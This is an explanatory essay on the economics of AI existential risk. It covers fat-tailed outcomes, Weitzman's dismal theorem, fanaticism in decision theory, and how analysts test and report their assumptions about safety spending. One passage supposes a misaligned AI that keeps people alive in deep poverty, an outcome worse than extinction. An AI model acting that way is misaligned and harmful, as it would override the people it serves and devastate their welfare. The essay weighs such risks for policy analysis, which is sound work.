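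Leaving digital minds out of the value of a successful future can matter more. In Jones's model with 10% growth and a γ of 2, V₀ is 325 and V₁ is 341.7, so AI adds 16.7. If people created digital minds whose total welfare matched their own, V₁ would double and the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 52%. But if those minds' suffering equaled 5% of human welfare, the gain would disappear, and a planner who gave them full weight would refuse to build AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

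## Fat tails and unbounded stakes

The formulas so far use averages, such as the average p or the average value of a future with AI, but some averages don't exist. If the future could hold almost any number of people or digital minds, the rare enormous cases may contribute so much that the average grows without limit as an analyst includes more of them.

The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8). The possibilities never end, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

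The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change and called his result the "dismal theorem" (*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, 2009). He wrote that it might also apply to other dangers, including "runaway computer systems", but he found climate change more worrying and admitted that this view might be mere intuition.

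### How limited data leave a fat tail

Most data come from the middle of a distribution, and curves that agree there can differ widely in the tail. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two probability curves for how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% on the fat-tailed one.

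The theorem starts from future consumption, written as e^y, where today's consumption is 1. If consumption falls by 90%, y is −2.3. Weitzman calculates how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That unit is worth more if the future is poor, and without discounting its average value is

∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. If y has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation s, the integral is e^(γ²s²/2). With γ of 2 and s of 0.1, people would give up 1.02 units today.

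In practice, people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, n. Large values of s become less likely as data accumulate, but never impossible. Averaging over all the possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose density far from the centre falls only as

1/|y|^(n+k)

where k measures how much people knew about s beforehand. In the bad tail, the quantity inside the integral is then proportional to

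e^(γ|y|)/|y|^(n+k)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite for any γ above zero and any finite amount of data. People's willingness to pay to escape the risk altogether depends on average utility, which contains e^((γ−1)|y|), so this version of the result holds only if γ is above 1. The expected loss is then infinite, and people would give up nearly all their consumption to escape the risk.

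The infinity comes from outcomes with extremely low consumption. With γ = 2 and n + k = 50, worse outcomes add less and less to the average until consumption falls to about a hundred-billionth of today's level, or less than a millionth of a dollar a year for an American who now consumes $40,000. Below that level, they add more and more. With n + k = 5, they start adding more once consumption has fallen by about 92%, so the theorem matters most when data are scarce.

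### A floor under consumption

People would die long before their consumption fell to a millionth of a dollar. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, D, below which everyone is dead and utility is zero. He derives it from λ, the value of a life as a multiple of annual consumption:

D = [1 + (γ−1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

When γ is 2, this equals 1/(1 + λ). He suggests a λ of about 100 for an individual life, and presumably much more for civilisation as a whole. The table shows what people would pay to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

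| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Willingness to pay, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

In the middle row, utility is 1,001 − 1/c, or 1,000 at today's consumption. Removing a 0.5% chance of losing it raises expected utility by 5 units. This is the same amount that cutting consumption to a sixth would take away, because 1/c would rise from 1 to 6. The answer is now finite, but it depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

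### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known climate models, doubted that the theorem applied to climate change. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explains what it would mean with an example about building near an earthquake fault. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might ban building within 100 metres of the fault. Considering rarer earthquakes would normally change that distance very little. If the theorem held, the distance would grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without limit.

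His first objection is that the utility function implies behavior no society exhibits. When γ is above 1 and consumption has no floor, it implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

The tail must also be extremely fat for the expected loss to be infinite. Weitzman's proof puts a fat tail on the logarithm of consumption. If instead the chance of consumption falling below a share c of today's level is proportional to c^a, expected utility is finite as long as γ is below a + 1. Nordhaus estimated a from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from other records of economic disasters. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, so even with the lowest estimate, γ would have to be above about 3.3 for the expected loss to be infinite. He considers that unusually high, although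 the finance studies that Elminejad and colleagues reviewed support values of up to 7.

This history is weak evidence about AI. The countries in the data could trade with and get help from the rest of the world, and a record of economies that survived cannot include an extinction.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If nobody can deflect the very worst asteroids, the loss from them is the same whatever governments do, so it shouldn't affect which policy they choose. Similarly, a fat tail of AI disasters is a reason to fund safety research only if the research makes those disasters less likely or less severe.

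In his 2011 reply, Weitzman called infinity a "side show". An analyst can easily remove it with a floor or a cut-off, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets that limit. He also argued that a policymaker who finds the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models equally credible shouldn't treat them equally. If one adviser tells a homeowner to buy full fire insurance and another says that such houses rarely burn down, the homeowner shouldn't decide by tossing a coin, because going without insurance could be the far more expensive mistake. This is a good argument for some insurance, but it doesn't show how much to buy.

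Two later papers narrowed the dispute. Antony Millner's *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* (2013) sorts the criticisms into three groups: the theorem may be irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, the tails may not be fat, or the utility function may be wrong. He found that modified versions of the theorem survive the first two criticisms but not the third, because the usual utility function isn't suited to such extreme outcomes. Weitzman himself called the infinite result "absurd" in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), but kept it as a "cautionary tale".

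### Why uncertainty about p is not enough

If extinction is worth zero, the expected loss from it can't exceed the value of the future, because the average probability of extinction can't exceed 1. Expert disagreement about that probability, however wide, can't by itself make the expected loss infinite. The loss can be infinite only if the value of the catastrophe or of the future is unbounded.

A misaligned AI could cause an outcome worse than extinction. With γ = 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, which gives today's consumption a utility of 6. If the AI kept people alive on a hundredth of today's consumption, their utility would be −93, and the loss would be 16.5 times as large as the loss from extinction. On a thousandth, it would be about 167 times as large. Applying Weitzman's floor would mean counting these people as dead, which removes the infinity but also assumes that no life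 is worse than death.

The other possibility is a future of unbounded size. Suppose the future will hold at least ten billion lives, and each tenfold increase in size makes a future less likely by the same factor. The table shows the expected number of lives if an analyst ignores futures with more than 10^16 lives, Bostrom's figure for a long future on Earth, or more than 10^52, his figure for a civilisation that spreads through space.

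| Each tenfold larger future is | Expected lives, cut off at 10^16 | Cut off at 10^52 |
|---|---|---|
| A twentieth as likely | 19 billion | 19 billion |
| A tenth as likely | 63 billion | 387 billion |
| A fifth as likely | 1 trillion | 7 × 10^22 |

The cut-off hardly matters in the first row but determines almost everything in the last. No record of past civilisations could show which row is right. Someone who counts future people equally and believes the last row would give up nearly everything for a small reduction in p.

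### Two infinities of opposite sign

The distribution of AI's possible outcomes also has a fat upper tail. Growiec and Prettner find that their case for caution fails only if utility has no upper limit. In Jones's model, a singularity has infinite value when γ is 1 or less. If the worst outcome is also infinitely bad, the expected value of going ahead is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

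In the standard utility function, utility from consumption alone is unbounded in both directions only when γ is exactly 1. It has an upper limit when γ is above 1 and a lower limit when γ is below 1. The total welfare of everyone who will ever live has neither limit, since a vast future could contain vast happiness or misery.

The problem appears in the Pasadena game, which is like the St. Petersburg game except that the possible results alternate between wins and losses. They contribute $1, −$1/2, +$1/3, −$1/4 and so on to the expected winnings. These contributions total about 69 cents when added in that order, but reordering them can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

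Cutting off both tails gives a definite answer, but the analyst can choose the answer by choosing the cut-offs. Suppose that good and bad futures are equally likely and that both follow the last row of the table. If the analyst cuts them off at the same size, the expected benefits and harms cancel. If the analyst includes good futures ten times larger than the largest bad ones, the expected benefits are twice the expected harms. Swapping the two cut-offs reverses that ratio.

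Weitzman warned that remedies can have fat tails too, since carbon dioxide buried underground might escape. Giving up AI also has a fat tail, because other catastrophes could still destroy humanity. The dismal theorem is therefore not a general argument for refusing to build AI.

### Four ways out

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate its recommendations. Maximising expected value has this effect when value is unbounded. For example, a 10^−30 chance of securing 10^52 lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, over a trillion times the number of people now alive.

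One solution is to put an upper limit on value. If a future with N lives is worth N/(N + 10^12), a trillion lives are worth 0.5, ten trillion are worth 0.91, and no future is worth more than 1. A society certain of ten trillion lives would then refuse to accept a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for a larger future, however large. But the limit also makes very large futures almost equal in value. If the same formula applies to suffering, a quadrillion miserable lives are nearly as bad as any larger number. The result also depends heavily on the choice of a trillion in the formula, and no evidence could show that this figure is right.

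Truncation leaves the value of each life unchanged and excludes futures above a certain size. This is reasonable when the limit comes from scientific evidence. Nordhaus used ancient ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the Earth by more than about 12°C. Physics also limits how many stars humanity could reach, but that limit allows 10^52 lives, which is too high to be useful, and any lower limit would be the analyst's choice.

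An analyst could instead ignore every outcome less likely than, say, one in a billion. Whether a danger counts then depends on how finely the analyst divides it. The analyst would ignore a one-in-a-million risk if it were split into 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a one-in-ten-billion chance. Weitzman objects to treating a probability as zero merely because it is small and imprecise.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) offers a less arbitrary way to draw the line, based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance for some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Almost every decision theory rules out dominated options, and Tarsney proposes that any other option is permissible.

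On its own, this rule settles few choices. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cost one. Compared with doing nothing, it has a better chance of saving two lives but a worse chance of avoiding a death, so neither option dominates. But people who care about the total value in the universe are very uncertain how much value it already contains. Tarsney proves that when this background uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble gives, for any total, a better chance of reaching at least that much, so it dominates doing nothing.

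This happens much less easily with long shots. In one example, an agent is 95% sure that the background value is within 500 lives of zero, and considers a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life.

| Prize | Chance of winning needed for a positive expected value | Chance needed for the gamble to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two lives saved | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | 0.30% |

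Someone might have to choose between saving one life for certain and taking a gamble with a small chance of securing an astronomically valuable future. The probability of success above which they are required to gamble is roughly 1 divided by the width of the background uncertainty, measured in lives. Tarsney thinks this width is at least a billion, so they are required to gamble if the chance of success is well above one in a billion. If the chance is 10^−30, they are permitted to decline.

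His rule doesn't use averages, so it can sometimes compare options whose expected values are infinite or undefined. One drawback is that what a person ought to do here may depend on how uncertain they are about galaxies they can never affect. The rule also gives little guidance if the universe is infinite, and below the threshold it permits either choice.

### Whether the AI case needs any of them

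If p is several percent, a government can justify safety spending without any of these methods. Shulman and Thornley argue for a $400 billion package that lowers the risk by at least one in a thousand, and their argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability or a vast future. The methods matter to someone who thinks p is one in a billion and still wants large sacrifices to reduce it, or who would delay AI for centuries for the sake of 10^52 lives.

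They can also matter to an individual donor who thinks p is high, because the donor's decision depends on how much a donation changes p. If the benefits of Shulman and Thornley's package were proportional to its cost, $400,000 would lower the risk by one in a billion. On average, that would save about eight people now alive, even if the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone. At Thorstad's figure of $100 per year of life, the best health charities could use the same money to save 4,000 years of life, enough to give about 100 people 40 more years each.

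The donor's case for AI safety therefore depends on a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference to future generations. Under Tarsney's rule, the threshold probability rises in proportion to the number of lives the surer option would save, so it is about one in ten million when that option would save 100 lives. The donor may choose either cause unless their background uncertainty is wider than about 100 billion lives, in which case the safety donation may become compulsory.

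## How analysts report and test their assumptions

Nobody knows the true inputs to these calculations, so most analysts publish results for several sets of values. They present tables of cutoffs, change one input at a time, look for break-even points or run random simulations. Each method can make a conclusion look more robust than it is.

### Tables and single changes

Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction for 80 combinations of γ, growth rate and discount rate. With γ of 1.5 or 2, all 40 cutoffs are about 0.3% or lower. All 80 combinations use the same subsistence level as the zero point for welfare, so the table does not show how much this apparent support for caution depends on that level. If a year of life is instead valued at six years' consumption, their main cutoff rises from 0.28% to 16%.

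Recalculating a few entries also helps catch errors. With γ of 1.5 and a 1% discount rate, the table gives 0.17% for both 5% and 10% growth, although faster growth should justify more risk. The model gives 0.11% for 5% growth. The text also once gives the main cutoff as 0.0028%, which is a hundred times too low.

Jones tests his 2025 spending model by changing one input at a time, and the best budget stays above 5% of GDP in all 11 variations. But changing two inputs together can reduce it to zero. Jones assumes that safety spending can remove at most 50% of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove 50% of that removable risk. If both figures are 20% instead, the best budget is zero. This combination is quite plausible, because someone who doubts that safety research can remove much of the risk probably also doubts that it works cheaply.

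### Break-even points

A break-even calculation gives the smallest risk at which any safety spending is worthwhile. Jones maps this threshold. The table gives three points on the threshold for a catastrophe ten years away, first with the costs in his model and then with the full ten years of costs, which his model leaves out.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Removable risk needed, Jones's costs | Removable risk needed, all ten years of costs |
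|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 percentage points | 7.8 points |
| 50% | 0.12 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 0.04 points | 0.36 points |

With a break-even point, readers don't need a precise p. They only have to judge whether the removable risk is above or below that point. But they learn little about how much to spend, and the best budget rises steeply just past the break-even point.

Gan's productivity thresholds for a regulator's promises are break-even points too. Gan also changes the structure of the model, which is rarer than changing only its numbers. In all ten versions of how safety research might work, guaranteeing minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers lowers the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a monthly risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. Someone who looked only at the main version could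 easily miss that the ceiling can raise the risk.

### Ten million simulations

In each of the 10 million simulations of Jones's spending model, a computer drew five inputs at random and worked out the best budget:

- p, from 0 to 2%
- the share of the risk that spending can remove, from 0 to 100%
- the share of that removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, from 0 to 99%
- the value of a life, from $5 million to $15 million
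- the time until the risk arrives, from 5 to 20 years

He fixed γ at 2 and the discount rate at 1%, and gave future people no weight. His results therefore vary only because of uncertainty about facts and about the value of a life, which is partly a moral choice.

Fixing γ has little effect on the result here because Jones sets the value of life separately. At his central inputs, the best budget is 19% of GDP if γ is 0.5 and 14% if it is 3. (In his model of whether to use AI at all, γ matters enormously.) Fixing the weight of future people is a much more serious limitation, since counting one future population more than doubles the average budget.

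The first three rows of the table are Jones's results. The last three are approximate recalculations using his ranges.

| | Main simulation | One future population counted | p drawn from 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best budgets, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best budget is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
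| Best single budget for a planner who doesn't know the inputs | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| Runs in which the best budget is zero, counting every year's cost | 85% | 55% | 50% |
| Best single budget, counting every year's cost | 0 | 3% | 4% |

The 8.1% is the average of the best budgets for each run, calculated as if the planner knew that run's inputs. A real planner has to choose one budget without knowing them, and the best choice can differ from that average. Suppose that p is 1% and spending can remove either all of the risk or none of it, with equal probability. The best budget is 23.2% of GDP in the first case and zero in the second, which averages 11.6%. But a planner who doesn't know which case holds should spend 15.8%, because even half of the possible benefit is worth a lot.

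The last two rows show a more serious problem, because running a model 10 million times cannot reveal a mistake that affects every run. When we count the cost of safety spending in every year, the best budget is zero in most runs of the main simulation.

### Ranges and correlations

Jones drew each input from a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. His range for p excludes anything above 2%, although the median AI researcher in the survey he cites says 5% or 10%. The distribution also gives only a 5% chance that p is below 0.1%, which is too low for someone who takes the sceptics seriously.

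Someone who is unsure of p to within a factor of ten or more might instead spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, so that 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10% are equally likely. The average p is then 1.4%, not far from Jones's 1%. At Jones's other central values, the break-even p is 2.4% when we count every year's cost. The chance that p is above that level is 21% with the wider spread and zero with Jones's range.

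Jones also drew p and the removable share independently. If AI is dangerous because controlling it is very hard, a high p should go with a low removable share. In his simulation, the removable risk averages 0.5 percentage points and can reach 2 points. If the two inputs moved in exactly opposite directions, it would average 0.33 points and could never exceed 0.5. But p could instead be high because companies are careless, and then more of the risk might be removable. Jones's ranges don't distinguish between these possibilities.

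### Lashkari's discussion

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, comments on Jones's paper in a set of slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023). (The date must be a mistake, since Jones's paper is from 2025.) He calls the paper "admirably bold" and argues that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. Most of his objections concern things that simulating the same model could not test.

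Safety spending may not be separate from AI development. In Jones's model, the only cost of safety is lower consumption, but Lashkari points out that most of the safety measures in a well-known proposal by AI researchers would also affect how AI develops. If those measures slow development, people also lose some of AI's benefits. Lashkari also notes that AI investment was then only about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's central safety budget of 15.8% would have been many times larger than the AI industry.

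Lashkari also doubts the survey estimates of p. People tend to overstate very small probabilities, and the wording of a question can influence the answer. He quotes critics who think the AI researcher survey was written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. These are reasons to distrust the exact medians, but they don't establish the right number.

He also asks what happens if people dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One way to model it is with a planner who chooses the action whose worst plausible result is least bad. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, this planner acts as if it were 20% and rejects AI under Jones's 4.9% cutoff. The same planner spends nothing on safety research if it is also plausible that the research achieves nothing, because the worst case is then a 20% risk that no amount of spending can reduce.

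Finally, Lashkari argues that Jones's planner chooses once, whereas a government could learn as it goes, starting with a modest budget and raising it if early research worked. This weakens the case for committing to any fixed share of GDP for ten years.

### Which inputs each analysis tests

The table shows how six of the main analyses treat the inputs. "Solved for" means the analyst calculates the highest acceptable p instead of assuming one.

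| Input | Jones (2024) | Jones (2025) | Growiec and Prettner | Bostrom (2026) | Gan | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (γ) | Varied | Fixed | Varied | Varied, over life-years | Fixed, over AI services | Left out |
| Size of AI's benefits | Varied | Mostly left out | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Left out |
| Catastrophe probability (p) | Solved for | Varied | Solved for | Varied | Varied | Fixed |
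| Safety productivity | Left out | Varied | Left out | Varied | Varied | Fixed at a minimum |
| Value of a life | Fixed | Varied | Fixed by the choice of zero | Not needed | Left out | Fixed |
| Background risk | Individual deaths only | Left out | Part of the discount rate | Individual deaths only | Left out | Fixed |
| Discount rate | Varied | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| Future people | Counted | One variant | Part of the discount rate | Left out | Left out | Mostly left out |
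| Sign of the future, digital minds, fat tails | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

None of the six tests the inputs in the last row. Agreement among them is no evidence that those inputs don't matter.

Gan reports risk and lost AI services separately, so readers have to decide how to weigh them against each other. Under his more cautious policy, customers lose 13% of five years' services instead of 4.1%, and the remaining risk of catastrophe is 2% instead of 8%. That policy is better if a catastrophe would be at least 1.5 times as bad as losing all five years of services. Most people would think a catastrophe far worse than that, but customers who cared only about those five years of services would choose the less cautious policy.

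### Moral inputs and averages

An analyst can reasonably average experts' figures for p because they are all estimates of the same chance. That reason doesn't apply to views about whether future people count, which aren't estimates of anything measurable.

Averaging can also let the view with the largest numbers determine the result. Someone who is 99% confident that future people don't count and 1% confident in a total view that counts 1.2 million future populations would count 12,000 populations on average. In the earlier example with a p of 20%, they would wait almost 30 years to launch AI, compared with eight months on the view they think is almost certainly right.

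If analysts instead average recommendations of eight months and 29 years, they get about 15 years, which neither view supports. Even for γ, which is partly empirical, the result depends on whether they average its values or the resulting cutoffs. In Jones's model with 10% growth, averaging γ values of 1 and 3 gives 2, which has a cutoff of 4.9%, while averaging the cutoffs for 1 and 3 gives about 18%.

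Giving a separate result for each moral view, or letting readers choose a view, is usually more informative than giving a single result. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built online tools for this. Its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare, and users can change the default inputs. In its Moral Parliament Tool, users give seats to different moral theories and choose how the parliament reaches decisions. The defaults still need checking, because many users will leave them unchanged.

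### Government guidance

The US Office of Management and Budget also gives federal agencies guidance on these choices, in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should use discount rates of 3% and 7%, and do a break-even calculation when they can't put a money value on important benefits. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, they should also formally analyze the probabilities. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2%, but a January 2025 executive order required the office to bring back the 2003 version. Moving from 2% back to 7% would cut the estimated benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package by more than a third.

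The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance, called for "switching values", its name for break-even points. It also set a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, falling in steps to 1% in the very long run. One percentage point of the 3.5% was an allowance for catastrophic risk, meaning events that would wipe out or radically change a policy's returns. That allowance is reasonable for a new road, but for a measure designed to prevent the catastrophe, an analyst should subtract from it whatever risk the measure would remove.

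### How the numbers reach the public

A 2025 *New York Times* column, reprinted as DT Next's *Future-proofing*, reported that Jones had found spending of at least 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion a year, justified in "almost every scenario". This is true of the 11 variations in which he changed one input at a time, but in his main simulation, spending that much was justified in 65% of runs. The column noted that spending would be a bad idea if the risk were low or mitigation hopeless. It also gave an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing AI's existential risk in 2024. That is about 0.03% of Jones's figure, so current spending could be far too low even if 1% is much too high.

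Researchers' own summaries can lose detail too. In a 2025 talk, Jones said that the acceptable risk falls to "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. In his published models, the acceptable risk is 4–5% when γ is 2 and 2% when γ is 3.

In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers published an essay on how much people should pay to prevent an AI apocalypse. A few days later he answered readers' questions about it in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), where he argues that Americans should be more comfortable with losing the trillions of dollars they have invested in AI, because the real costs and benefits may run to quadrillions or quintillions.

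Getting from quadrillions to quintillions of dollars by counting lives alone means giving weight to people who don't exist yet. Even at the US value of $10 million a life, $1 quintillion would take about 12 times today's world population. However large the stakes, a particular safety rule is worth its cost only if it lowers p by enough, and analysts still have to argue that it does.

When asked how society should share AI's gains, Wolfers replies that this is a question of ethics and that his PhD gives him no extra authority on it. How much future people count is also a question of ethics, and economists have no extra authority on that either.

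### What to look for in an estimate

Readers first need to check what kind of number an analysis reports. For example, the 87.5% of consumption that Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up is a willingness to pay, not a recommended budget.

A probability may also depend on an earlier event. Growiec and Prettner write that even on Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year. In their main case, the figure is 25%. But the calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, and in their illustration of LeCun's view there is only a 0.5% chance of that. Including that chance lowers the payment from 25% to about 0.14% of consumption.

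A result can stay the same because the author changed two assumptions together. Gan finds that his productivity thresholds are the same whether the risk at full speed is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%, because he lowers the regulator's ceiling in step with the risk. If the ceiling stayed fixed and the risk were 25%, the minimum productivity needed to keep both promises would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35 of the fitted value. Gan provides a web page that runs the model, where readers can try some changes themselves.

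It also helps readers to know an author's interests and methods. Jones discloses that Anthropic, which now employs him, approached him only after his 2026 article was in proofs. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and wrote the simulation code, and that he checked the output. Both disclosures make it more useful for someone else to recalculate the results, but neither is a reason to reject them.
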